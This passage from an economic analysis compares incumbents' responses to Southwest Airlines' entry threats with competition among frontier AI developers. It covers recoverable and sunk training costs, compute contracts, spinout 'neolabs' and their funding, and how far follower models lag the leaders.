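Goolsbee and Syverson followed 704 threatened routes between 1993 and 2004, using a 10% sample of all domestic tickets. They compared each major airline's fares on a route with its fares there two to three years before the threat, allowing for changes that affected all of that airline's routes. By the quarter in which Southwest began serving both airports, fares had fallen by 17%. Once Southwest had been flying the route for some time, they were 29% below their original level, so more than half of the total fall came before Southwest flew the route.

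Fares began to fall about nine months before Southwest served both airports on a route. This timing is plausible, because Southwest usually announced its arrival at a new airport about six months ahead, and people in the industry would often have heard sooner. Lower airport costs do not seem to explain the cuts, because fares still fell by 15% after accounting for changes in the same airlines' fares on other routes from the same airports. The cuts also did not spread to nearby airports. When Southwest threatened a route to Chicago Midway, incumbents did not lower their fares to O'Hare, Chicago's main airport.

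These results are evidence against the strong form of contestability, although they are also sometimes taken as support for the theory. Southwest was well known and growing long before it threatened any particular route. If its general ability to expand had kept fares at cost, incumbents would have had no room to cut them by 17% when Southwest threatened their specific routes, or to cut them again when it arrived.

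The incumbents may also have lost less profit than the fare cuts suggest. Goolsbee and Syverson estimate that passenger numbers on threatened routes had risen by about 22% by the time fares were 17% lower, which would have left revenue almost unchanged (0.83 × 1.22 ≈ 1.01). Extra passengers cost little to carry on flights that would have left anyway. However, the passenger estimate is very imprecise, and Goolsbee says in Chicago Booth's *The Threat of Southwest Airlines* that airlines making such cuts "will earn far less money".

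### Why cut fares early?

An incumbent airline that cuts fares before it has a competitor gives up profit immediately, when it could wait and cut them once the newcomer starts flying. Cutting early makes sense only if it keeps the newcomer away or leaves the incumbent in a stronger position after the newcomer arrives.

To tell these motives apart, Goolsbee and Syverson looked at 223 routes that Southwest began flying as soon as it reached the second airport. Southwest had announced these flights in advance, so incumbents had almost no chance of preventing them. Fares on these routes showed no statistically significant fall before Southwest arrived, which suggests that the early cuts elsewhere were meant to deter Southwest. But the difference between the two groups of routes was not statistically significant either, so Goolsbee and Syverson do not rule out the other motive.

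Customer loyalty could serve both purposes. Cheap tickets encourage people to fly more with the incumbent and collect more miles, which makes them less likely to switch later. An earlier draft of the study found smaller fare cuts on holiday routes than on routes with more business travellers, who use loyalty programmes most. The study found no clear evidence that airlines added seats to discourage Southwest, and their existing flights became fuller.

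If the aim was to keep Southwest out, it usually failed. By the end of 2004, Southwest had entered 533 of the 704 threatened routes.

### The same test on newer data

Lawford (2025), in *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats*, repeated the analysis for 1999 to 2022 and found a weaker response in fares. Incumbents cut fares by 6–8% in the two quarters after Southwest began serving both airports, and by 16–18% once it flew the route. The early cut is not statistically significant when the calculation allows for correlation between quarters in an airline's fares on the same route. The later cut is significant either way.

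Lawford reviews other studies of how incumbents responded to Southwest. Tan, and Daraban and Fournier, looked at the year before Southwest started flying a route and did not identify threatened routes separately. Ethiraj and Zhou used a method closer to Goolsbee and Syverson's. The studies measure changes from different starting points, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Period | Fares before Southwest flew the route | Fares after it started |
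|---|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee and Syverson | 1993–2004 | Down 17% | Down up to 29% |
| Daraban and Fournier | 1993–2006 | Down 4–6% | Down up to 20% |
| Tan | 1993–2009 | No cut | Down up to 16% |
| Ethiraj and Zhou | 2003–2012 | No cut | Down 11–18% |
| Lawford | 1999–2022 | Down 6–8%, uncertain | Down 16–18% |

All five studies found substantial fare cuts after Southwest arrived, but their results differ on whether the threat alone had much effect. Goolsbee and Syverson's 17% is the largest estimate and isn't typical.

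Lawford has two concerns about the earlier result. Until 1998, Southwest reported each leg of a journey as a separate ticket, which makes return fares hard to reconstruct. Fares on the threatened routes had also been falling for about two years before Southwest served both airports. Southwest may have chosen routes where fares were already falling for some other reason, although Lawford thinks it more likely that the incumbents expected Southwest to arrive.

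His own most striking result is that incumbents were offering about 30% more seats by the time Southwest served both airports, and 43% more when it entered the route. He concludes that airlines have moved from cutting fares to adding seats, which may deter an entrant more effectively because it is harder to reverse. Ethiraj and Zhou found almost the same increases among full-service incumbents, but none among low-cost ones.

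The timing gives some reason for doubt. Eighteen months before Southwest served both airports, seats had already increased by about 11%. Southwest would not normally have announced its plans until roughly a year later. The incumbents may simply have been responding to growing demand, which may also have attracted Southwest. Lawford's sample also has only 78 routes, and nearly 60% of them became threatened when Southwest arrived in Denver or Atlanta. He includes only routes that Southwest eventually entered, so his results cannot show whether extra seats ever kept it away.

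In studies Lawford describes, Goetz and Shapiro found that threatened airlines also became more likely to sell seats on each other's flights, and Ma found that airlines with less debt cut fares more aggressively when Southwest threatened a route. A financially strong incumbent may therefore respond more forcefully to a threat, even though it can better afford to ignore it.

### A possible entrant and an imminent one

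The airline evidence gives some support to the claim that an incumbent may cut its prices when it expects a particular competitor to enter soon. It does not support the broader claim that a lone seller must charge a competitive price whenever others are free to enter.

Gayle and Wu, in a study Lawford also reviews, found that a less specific threat can have little effect on fares. They counted as a potential entrant any airline that served both ends of a route but didn't fly it. Each additional potential entrant lowered the typical fare by about 1%, or 2% if it had a hub at one of the airports, compared with 4.5% for each additional airline that flew the route. Incumbents had more reason to take Southwest seriously because it had much lower costs than most of its rivals and a record of entering the routes it threatened.

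The closest AI equivalent to an airline that already serves both airports would be a company that has the money, staff and computing power for a frontier model and sells a slightly weaker one to the same customers. The possibility of somebody one day founding a new laboratory is a much less specific threat. If developers behaved like airlines, a dominant one could keep most of its rents while it faced only that general threat, and might begin to lose them shortly before a serious challenger released its model.

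The incumbent would need to know that the challenger was coming. Southwest had to negotiate for gates and sell tickets months in advance, so its rivals had plenty of warning. An AI company can keep a model secret until the day it is released. A dominant developer might then respond too late, or it might try to stay ahead of challengers that do not exist.

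## Which costs of a frontier model can be recovered

An AI developer that leaves the market has less to sell or reuse than an airline that abandons a route. How much the developer's investors could get back depends mainly on whether it owned or rented its computers and whether a larger company wants its staff.

### The final run and the research before it

Published training costs often cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power and spending, estimated this cost for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 by assuming that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, all near the middle of those ranges, the run would have cost about $350 million.

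A developer spends far more on working out what the final training run should be than on the run itself. It tests ideas at different scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only 9.6% of that to final runs. It reports a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on this kind of computing, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs.

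These shares are rough because OpenAI's total comes from documents for investors that included projections for the end of 2024, and because the training cost of MiniMax's video models is especially uncertain. Without those models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. But the final run would still be a minority of the spending even if the estimates were off by a factor of two.

Anthropic published newer figures in October 2026, when it filed to go public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Of that, it spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and an estimated $5.93 billion or more on training, research and internal use.

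Money spent on experiments and final runs can't be recovered, but a later entrant may not need to repeat all the experiments. It can read published research, hire people who know what worked, or learn from a rival's product that something is possible. Denain and Wu therefore expect followers to devote a larger share of their computing to final runs than the leader does. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, so the evidence is inconclusive. A low figure for a follower's final run, such as the one widely quoted for DeepSeek, doesn't show what an entrant that started with less knowledge would have to spend.

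### Rented computing time

An entrant that rents computers by the hour can't get its money back, but it can stop paying whenever it likes. Large developers usually give up some of that freedom to secure enough capacity. Tom's Hardware lists the terms of Anthropic's main contracts:

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract and fails to put it right |
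| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract and fails to put it right |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in early 2027 |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery dates |

Anthropic owes Google and Amazon their minimum payments even if it leaves the computers idle. Reuters, as cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, reported that about 80% of an earlier total of at least $518 billion in computing commitments was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Other published totals are as high as $807 billion because they count more contracts and include spending that may not happen.

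A contract like this commits a company to a loss before it has spent the money. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* warns that Anthropic could struggle to meet its commitments if its revenue growth slowed much further. A new company would face the same danger with no revenue. Its investors could abandon it and leave the supplier with unpaid bills, but a supplier that foresees this may ask for a large deposit or a guarantee from a richer partner.

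The entrant could reduce the risk by renting for shorter periods. Anthropic buys some short-term capacity when demand exceeds its supply, and says it usually costs more per unit. A cautious entrant therefore has to pay more for capacity to keep its exit costs low.

### Owned chips, buildings and power

A company that owns its chips can sell them or rent them out. SpaceX, whose AI business develops the Grok models, built data centres quickly and now rents some of the capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google, Epoch AI reports. Anthropic's payments to SpaceXAI should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. A developer that fell behind could recover part of its investment by renting capacity to the companies that beat it.

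The price of a used chip depends on what its next owner expects to earn from it. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj put the retail value of 350,000 H100s at about $10 billion, or $28,600 each. A chip that earns $2 an hour without interruption brings in about $17,500 a year, so it would repay its price in about 20 months. It would take 26 months at $1.50 an hour and 13 months at $3. Electricity, buildings and idle time would lengthen these periods.

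Companies and investors disagree about how long this income lasts. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its assumption to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that two or three years was more realistic for AI chips. A chip that loses value evenly over six years is worth two-thirds of its price after two years, but only one-third if it lasts three years. A chip may also stop being worth running while it still works, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

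Data centres last longer but can't be moved. An owner can sell the site along with its power connection, which may be valuable where new connections are slow to get. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. A developer could recover that spending only if the upgrades raised the price a buyer paid for the site. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres, so whether it can recover these costs will matter more to it than when it only rented.

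The resale price of a failed laboratory's chips also depends on why it failed. If a rival had a better model, that rival might want the chips. But if customers were spending less on AI, many owners would be selling at once, as airlines were when travel collapsed after September 2001. The chips would currently have many possible buyers, because companies other than the leading developers use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also thinks the top developers may use a much larger share within a few years, which would leave fewer independent buyers.

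### Staff, data and customers

Salaries are sunk, but an entrant can pay its staff partly in shares. Investors then put less cash at risk, and employees bear some of the loss if the company fails, but employees who see this danger will ask for more shares or a higher salary.

Spending on data is only slightly easier to recover. Azoulay and colleagues describe the work of collecting, storing and cleaning data, and note that unsettled copyright law may push developers to buy licences. A developer leaving the market can recover money from a licence only if its terms allow another company to take it over. The developer might also be able to sell a cleaned dataset, unless the law or the original licence prevents the sale.

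Winning customers can cost more than serving them. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, but only 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and the fees it pays to partners that sell its models. Those selling costs came to about $3.1 billion, compared with $2.38 billion for serving. Anthropic also spent up to an estimated $640 million on free access. An entrant could not recover such spending, although another company might pay to take over customers who had long contracts or had built the model into their software.

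### A sample budget of $1 billion

Suppose an entrant spends $1 billion over a year, including $600 million on computing, and then gives up. All the amounts and resale values in this example are assumptions. The final training run accounts for $80 million of the computing spending, or 13%, which is within the range that Denain and Wu found.

The renter has no further obligations when it leaves. The owner spends $450 million on chips, $100 million on a building with a power connection, and $50 million on electricity and upkeep. After a year it sells the chips for 60% of what they cost and the building for 80%.

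| Item | Spending | Recovered by a renter | Recovered by an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $600m | 0 | $350m |
| Salaries | $220m | 0 | 0 |
| Winning customers | $130m | 0 | 0 |
| Data licences | $50m | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $1,000m | 0 | $350m |
| Sunk share | | 100% | 65% |

If the chips sold for only 30% of their cost, the owner would recover $215 million and the sunk share would rise to 79%.

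The table overstates the advantage of owning because the owner gets less computing for its money in the first year. At $2 an hour, $600 million rents about 34,000 H100s for a year, while $450 million buys fewer than 16,000 at $28,600 each. To do as much work as the renter that year, the owner would have to spend about $1.3 billion on computing. With the same resale values, its sunk share would be only 55%, but it would lose about $940 million in total, close to the renter's $1 billion. If the chips sold for 30% of their cost, the owner would lose about $1.24 billion, more than the renter.

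A company that rents out chips has to charge enough to cover their loss of value, so the entrant pays for that loss whether it rents or owns. The entry condition depends on the loss in dollars. If the incumbent took six months to respond, a sunk cost of $1 billion would protect its profits of up to $2 billion a year.

A long rental contract could make the loss much larger. If the renter had signed for three years at $600 million a year and left after the first, it would still owe $1.2 billion. Even if it could sublet the capacity at half price, its total loss would be $1.6 billion. With a 90-day notice period, it would owe only about $150 million on leaving, for a total loss of $1.15 billion.

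Learning from the leader could help the entrant more than owning chips. The budget includes $520 million for experiments and failed runs. If the entrant could skip three-quarters of that work, it would save $390 million in unrecoverable costs.

A budget of this size is probably too small for the frontier. OpenAI spent five times as much on computing for research and training in 2024 alone, and Epoch AI says the company has committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds in 2026. A newcomer that had to match this spending would risk far more money, even if the shares in the table stayed the same.

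### Why a trained model loses value

A failed developer may recover little by selling its model if competing models have improved. The model does not wear out, and a buyer can copy it at almost no cost, but customers pay for it only to the extent that it is better than the alternatives. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer when the entrant's model does it and $6 when a free open-weight model does it, and both cost the same to run. The entrant can charge at most $4 above running costs. If a new open-weight model raises the $6 to $9, the entrant can charge at most $1 above running costs, even though its own model works as well as before.

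A frontier model can lose its lead quickly. Epoch AI expects capabilities that first appear at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year, and concludes that a fixed level of capability would be a hard advantage to keep. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, says that leads on benchmarks (standard tests of models) have a half-life of six to 12 months. If the value of a lead fell at the same rate, between a quarter and a half of it would be left after a year. PitchBook thinks customers' cost of switching developers does not fade in the same way. A developer's customers may therefore be worth more to a buyer than its model.

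A developer that has published its weights can't expect to sell them for much, since anyone can already get a copy. If it has kept them secret, buyers may still be able to use an open-weight model instead, which would limit the price. A buyer might want the developer's data, code and experiment records more than the model itself, because they would help the buyer train its next model.

### Selling the team

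The people who trained a model often know more than they have written down. Azoulay and colleagues describe part of model training as a craft, in which experienced staff develop a feel for choices that textbooks do not cover. They compare it with the early years of genetic engineering, when the science was public but the technique spread slowly because newcomers had to learn it by working with the pioneers. An AI company that fails still has this knowledge as long as its team stays together.

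The company does not own its employees, so its investors receive nothing if staff leave one by one for other laboratories. But a larger company may pay for an orderly transfer by hiring the main staff and licensing the models without buying the whole business.

Vipra and Korinek listed Inflection AI, whose investors included Microsoft and Nvidia, among the leading laboratories in 2023. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence. That was a little over 40% of the roughly $1.5 billion Inflection had raised. Character.AI, which made chatbots using its own models, had raised less than $200 million. Later in 2024, Google reportedly paid it about $2.7 billion for a licence and rehired its founders.

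In the sample budget, a deal on Inflection's terms would return about $430 million and reduce the renter's sunk share from 100% to 57%. An investor could not count on such a deal, because both companies had founders whom a large firm badly wanted. Offers might also disappear in a general slump, when chips would be hardest to sell.

The prospect of such a deal makes entry less risky, which should strengthen the threat to a dominant developer. But the buyer may be the dominant developer itself, which could end a challenge by hiring the challenger's researchers. Investors might then fund new laboratories mainly in the hope of such a deal, and the dominant developer would pay part of its profits to a series of entrants without necessarily lowering its prices.

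### Assets that matter more than the model

Azoulay and colleagues argue that incumbents owe their protection less to their models than to complementary assets, the other things a company needs to turn an invention into a product that people will pay for. They name six:

- computers and software for training
- the ability to run models for many users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
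- private training data
- feedback from users that improves the model

They think neither patents nor secrecy will keep rivals out for long, because researchers change jobs and leaks are hard to prevent. But a rival that knows how to build a good model still needs these assets, and large technology companies control many of them. They therefore expect a few companies to dominate foundation models, the general models that others build on, while newcomers mostly make applications that use them.

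The main evidence is the leak of Meta's Llama model. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access, someone put the model online, including its weights. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from startups and academic groups were based on Llama or its direct descendants, but customers still adopted the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in large numbers. The free model evidently helped newcomers experiment without removing the incumbents' advantages in serving and selling models. However, Llama was not as good as the best closed models, so the leak does not show what would happen if a newcomer obtained a model as good as those.

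Later events have fit the prediction less well. The OECD's count of developers on its economic frontier has risen to eight, although the theory implies there should be fewer. Anthropic has reached the frontier with computing power rented from Google and Amazon, two of the large companies that were expected to keep such assets to themselves. Both own shares in Anthropic and so profit from its success. An entrant may therefore not need to own complementary assets if their owners have reason to supply it, though it then depends on companies that could later refuse.

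Azoulay and colleagues allow that cheaper training methods could reduce the value of large computing systems, and that the most important assets may not exist yet, so new companies might come to control them. They also suggest that one large company, unlike its large rivals, could give its models away to strengthen its other businesses, as Meta was doing at the time.

Counting safety procedures among these assets complicates the hope that a dominant developer would spend more on safety. An incumbent with an established safety programme may find it easier to satisfy regulators and win customers' trust. Strict safety rules could then strengthen its lead, much as European privacy rules increased concentration among web service providers. A newcomer would have to build a comparable programme before it could sell anything, and most of that spending would be sunk. Safety spending could therefore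 help protect the profits that pay for it, but only if regulators and customers can see it.

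## Where new frontier labs come from: departing researchers and investors

A new developer can threaten an incumbent only if it has people who know how to train a frontier model and investors who will pay for the attempt before there is a product. Most of the people come from the incumbents. A company they leave to start is called a spinout, and journalists call the recent AI spinouts neolabs. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 of them, with about $40 billion raised. Radical Ventures invests in several, so it has a reason to describe them favourably. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports a narrower count by The Economist, which found 29 neolabs in two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product.

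### Why researchers can leave and compete

In many places, employers can make staff sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to join or start a rival for some time after leaving. California has treated these agreements as void since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. OpenAI and Anthropic are based there, so their researchers can resign and start a competitor the next day, provided they leave the company's code and trade secrets behind. They can still use their general skill and experience, including the craft knowledge that Azoulay and colleagues described.

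California's ban on non-competes helps researchers leave to start new labs, but it is probably not decisive. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and English courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable. Yet Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolab founders from DeepMind, more than from the other three leading developers combined. Some of those founders may have worked in California, and a non-compete of a few months only delays a departure.

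In *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit* (2007), the economist Steven Klepper argued that many early American car companies were founded by employees who quit because their managers would not pursue an idea they believed in. The most successful car makers produced the most spinouts, and those spinouts tended to outlast other new firms. If AI follows the same pattern, a dominant developer's most dangerous challengers would be founded by people it had trained.

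Several new AI developers were also founded after disputes at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction, including its approach to safety. Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after failing to take control of the organisation, and later founded xAI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, helped lead the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 and left the following year to found Safe Superintelligence (SSI). An incumbent can't prevent such departures by charging less for its models.

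### Six new developers

Anthropic is the best evidence that a spinout can catch its parent. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023 and matched OpenAI's GPT-4 about a year later. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In November it went public in the largest stock-market debut on record. Including a private sale to business partners, the deal raised $107.3 billion, Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports. Starting a lab was much cheaper when Anthropic began. Radical Ventures calculates that Anthropic and OpenAI together had raised only $5.3 billion by the time ChatGPT appeared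 in late 2022.

Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with eleven researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It raised $12 billion in 2024 and $20 billion in January 2026. Its Grok 3 model scored about as well as the best models on several public tests in February 2025, but few customers switched. In January 2026, Grok's website had 3.4% of the world's chatbot traffic and ChatGPT had 64.5%, according to Reuters figures in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk face à une fuite de talents* (2026). Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and by the end of March all eleven researchers had left. Musk said that xAI had not been built properly and he was rebuilding it from the foundations. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that the business, now called SpaceXAI, later laid off about 60 people who worked on its image and video tool.

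Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Five months later it released a small but capable open-weight model, and by September 2025 it had raised about €2.8 billion, some of it debt. Its models have not matched the leading American ones, and it sells mainly to companies and governments that want a European supplier or control over their own systems.

SSI has raised about $8 billion since June 2024 and plans to release nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* puts SSI's staff at around 50. One of SSI's three founders, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025.

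Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. It raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion and now earns more than $100 million a year, according to Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones*. Its main product, Tinker, helps customers adapt models to their own needs. Its first large model, Inkling, ranked thirteenth of about a hundred on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks. In November 2026 the company was close to raising another $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion.

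Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) reports that the company has raised about $4.7 billion. It released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, when the fifth-best model scored 54. It also trailed the best Chinese open models. Beam scored 44.4 on one coding test in Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), almost 30 points behind a DeepSeek model.

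| Developer | Time to first general model | Time to a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 2 years | About 3 years |
| xAI | 4 months | 19 months |
| Mistral | 5 months | Not reached |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 17 months | Not reached |
| Reflection AI | 31 months | Not reached |
| SSI | None released | Unknown |

Two of the six reached the frontier, three have settled in a niche for now, and SSI has not shown the public anything to judge. Three of the six have lost founders, and one of those, xAI, now belongs to a larger company. These are among the best-known and best-funded entrants, so the success rate for all new developers is lower. Adding just Inflection and Character.AI, whose founders went to Microsoft and Google, would bring it down to two in eight. Both companies that reached the frontier started by mid-2023, before costs rose to their present level.

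### The newest spinouts

Investors have since become willing to pay far more for a team alone. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, which uses AI agents to automate research. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that the company had 43 people and had raised $1.2 billion by 2 December. Ineffable Intelligence, led by David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, has raised $1.1 billion to build systems that learn from experience instead of human writing. AMI Labs, led by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, has raised about $1 billion for models that predict how the physical world changes. *The Virgin Unicorns* lists an even better-funded newcomer, Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded in 2025 and which has raised $16.2 billion without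 a product.

Many of these founders avoid competing directly with the leaders. Low (2026) reports that a large group of leading researchers think today's language models have reached a dead end. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* that Adaption Labs has raised that sum to work on smaller, cheaper models. A laboratory that pursues a different method offers a dominant developer's customers no alternative for years. If the method works, however, it could make the incumbent's product obsolete even if the incumbent cuts its prices.

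FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates when each of six neolabs will have one of the world's five best models. Its median dates are in 2031 or early 2032 for SSI, Reflection and Thinking Machines, and between 2036 and 2039 for Ineffable, Discovery Loop and AMI. The ranges are very wide (November 2027 to July 2039 for SSI), and a similar forecast in 2021 might well have dismissed Anthropic. But FutureSearch expects even the best-equipped neolab to have only roughly a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI is building towards.

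### Why investors fund unlikely challengers

The entry condition can't explain why investors fund a company like Discovery Loop. With $1.2 billion at risk and a six-month response lag, the company would need to earn $2.4 billion a year at the incumbent's current price to meet the condition. Its backers can't be expecting close to that much when it has only begun to share early results.

The investors may instead be betting on a small chance of a very large return. If a successful company would be worth $1 trillion and the first investors ended up with 10% of it, their share would be worth $100 billion. Ignoring interest, a chance of success above 1.2% would then justify the $1.2 billion. Radical Ventures describes the same logic for a portfolio, in which most neolabs will fail to reach the frontier but one that does may cover the losses on all the others.

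This calculation doesn't depend on the incumbent's current price, so a limit price would not keep such an entrant out. An incumbent that knows this has little reason to cut its price early. Airlines seem to have reasoned similarly, since Goolsbee and Syverson found no significant early fare cuts on routes where Southwest's arrival was already settled. Abundant capital could therefore shorten a dominant developer's lead without lowering its prices until a challenger had a product to sell.

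The payoff from backing a new lab also depends on how long its profits would last. If investors thought each new leader would quickly lose its profits to the next entrant, no lab would be worth $1 trillion and few people would fund one. Heavy investment in challengers is therefore a sign that investors expect the eventual winner to be hard to displace.

FutureSearch thinks the incumbents will automate their own research and pull further ahead, so it infers from the funding that neolab investors expect AI progress to slow. That doesn't quite follow, because investors could also profit if a larger company took over the team, which Radical Ventures treats as the ordinary outcome.

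### Hiring raids, rented computers and shared investors

New labs can also lose their researchers. Radical Ventures says incumbents offer staff at struggling new labs ten times their pay. Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* reports that about a third of the Thinking Machines team has left, some of them for Meta. Cadena 3 reports that two Thinking Machines co-founders returned to OpenAI.

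An incumbent may find it cheaper to pay key researchers to stay than to fight a price war. For a developer with $80 billion in yearly revenue, a 10% price cut costs $8 billion a year if sales volume stays the same, while paying 100 researchers $20 million each costs $2 billion. Customers gain nothing from the higher pay, but it still comes out of the incumbent's rents. Countering the threat of spinouts could therefore use up money that might have gone to safety, even if prices never fell.

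Most neolabs also depend on companies they hope to challenge. SSI relied mainly on Google's chips until Nvidia invested in July 2026 (余, 2026, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*). Thinking Machines and Ineffable use Google's cloud, and Discovery Loop has Google as a cloud partner. Reflection rents computers from SpaceX for $150 million a month under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Radical Ventures considers guaranteed multi-year access to computing power a tighter constraint than money. A dominant developer with its own cloud could deprive a challenger of computing power by declining to renew its contract, although the developer would lose the revenue.

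Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it sells chips to everyone and would probably have less bargaining power over a single dominant customer. It is the most active corporate investor in these companies. Its $5 billion investment is over 60% of what SSI has raised. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia was in talks to supply about half of that company's new funding.

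Some investors own shares in both established labs and new ones. The venture firm Sequoia helped lead Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 and has also backed SSI, Reflection and Ineffable. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and has invested in Anthropic and Discovery Loop. Such investors would lose on one holding if another started a price war, so they might steer a new company towards a niche. OpenAI evidently worried that shared investors would instead help its rivals. Reuters reported in 2024 that it had asked its investors not to back certain competitors, including Anthropic, xAI and SSI. Shared ownership has not stopped investors from funding new labs so far.

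### If the money stopped

Neolabs with little revenue would suffer first in a slump. Reflection's SpaceX lease costs $150 million a month. In about two and a half years, the lease alone would use up all the money the company has raised. SSI has a small staff and could probably last longer, unless it spent heavily on computing. Many researchers would return to the incumbents, which would then face fewer challengers and could hire more cheaply.

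A well-funded incumbent could wait out a slump. Anthropic expected to receive about $85 billion from its share sales even before it enlarged the offering, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is more than twice what Radical Ventures' 40 neolabs have raised combined. But a slump could hurt Anthropic too, because its purchase commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion by November.

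The remaining threat would come from entrants that don't need venture capital. Meta can pay for AI out of its advertising profits, and governments may invest for their own reasons, as Britain's Sovereign AI fund did in Ineffable. These entrants could buy chips and hire researchers cheaply while other buyers were short of money. A dominant developer that had outlasted the neolabs might face only a few potential challengers, each much richer than a startup.

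## How quickly followers catch up with the leader

A challenger with enough money and staff still needs time to build a model as good as the incumbent's. This delay, called the capability lag, determines how long the incumbent stays ahead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that a follower can match the leader at coding and still be worse in other fields or overall. Any estimate of the lag therefore applies only to the tests used to measure it.

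### Measuring the lag

The usual method looks back from a follower's new model to the first time a leader did as well. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as

gap = *D* − *T*,

where *D* is the release date of the follower's model and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model (one whose weights are secret) scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

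By then, however, the best closed model scored 60, nine points more than Z.ai's. The 3.4 months don't measure how long Z.ai would need to make up that difference. scaling01 therefore separates a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, from a forward-looking gap, the time until the follower reaches the leader's current level.

How far a follower is behind the leader's past performance can differ noticeably from how long it needs to reach the leader's current level. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines over 50 benchmarks into a single scale. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scores 152.7 on it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.4 seven months earlier, so GLM-5.2 is at least seven months behind by the first measure. The leader in June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3. Open-weight models had gained about 6 points in the previous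 six and a half months, and at that pace they would need about nine more months to gain the missing 8.6.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI's margin of error puts GLM-5.2's score between about 149 and 160, so even if every other score were exact, the backward-looking gap could be anywhere from about two months to more than ten.

### The newest estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or 7 points. Its May 2026 update put the lag at four months, or 8 points, for the period since January.

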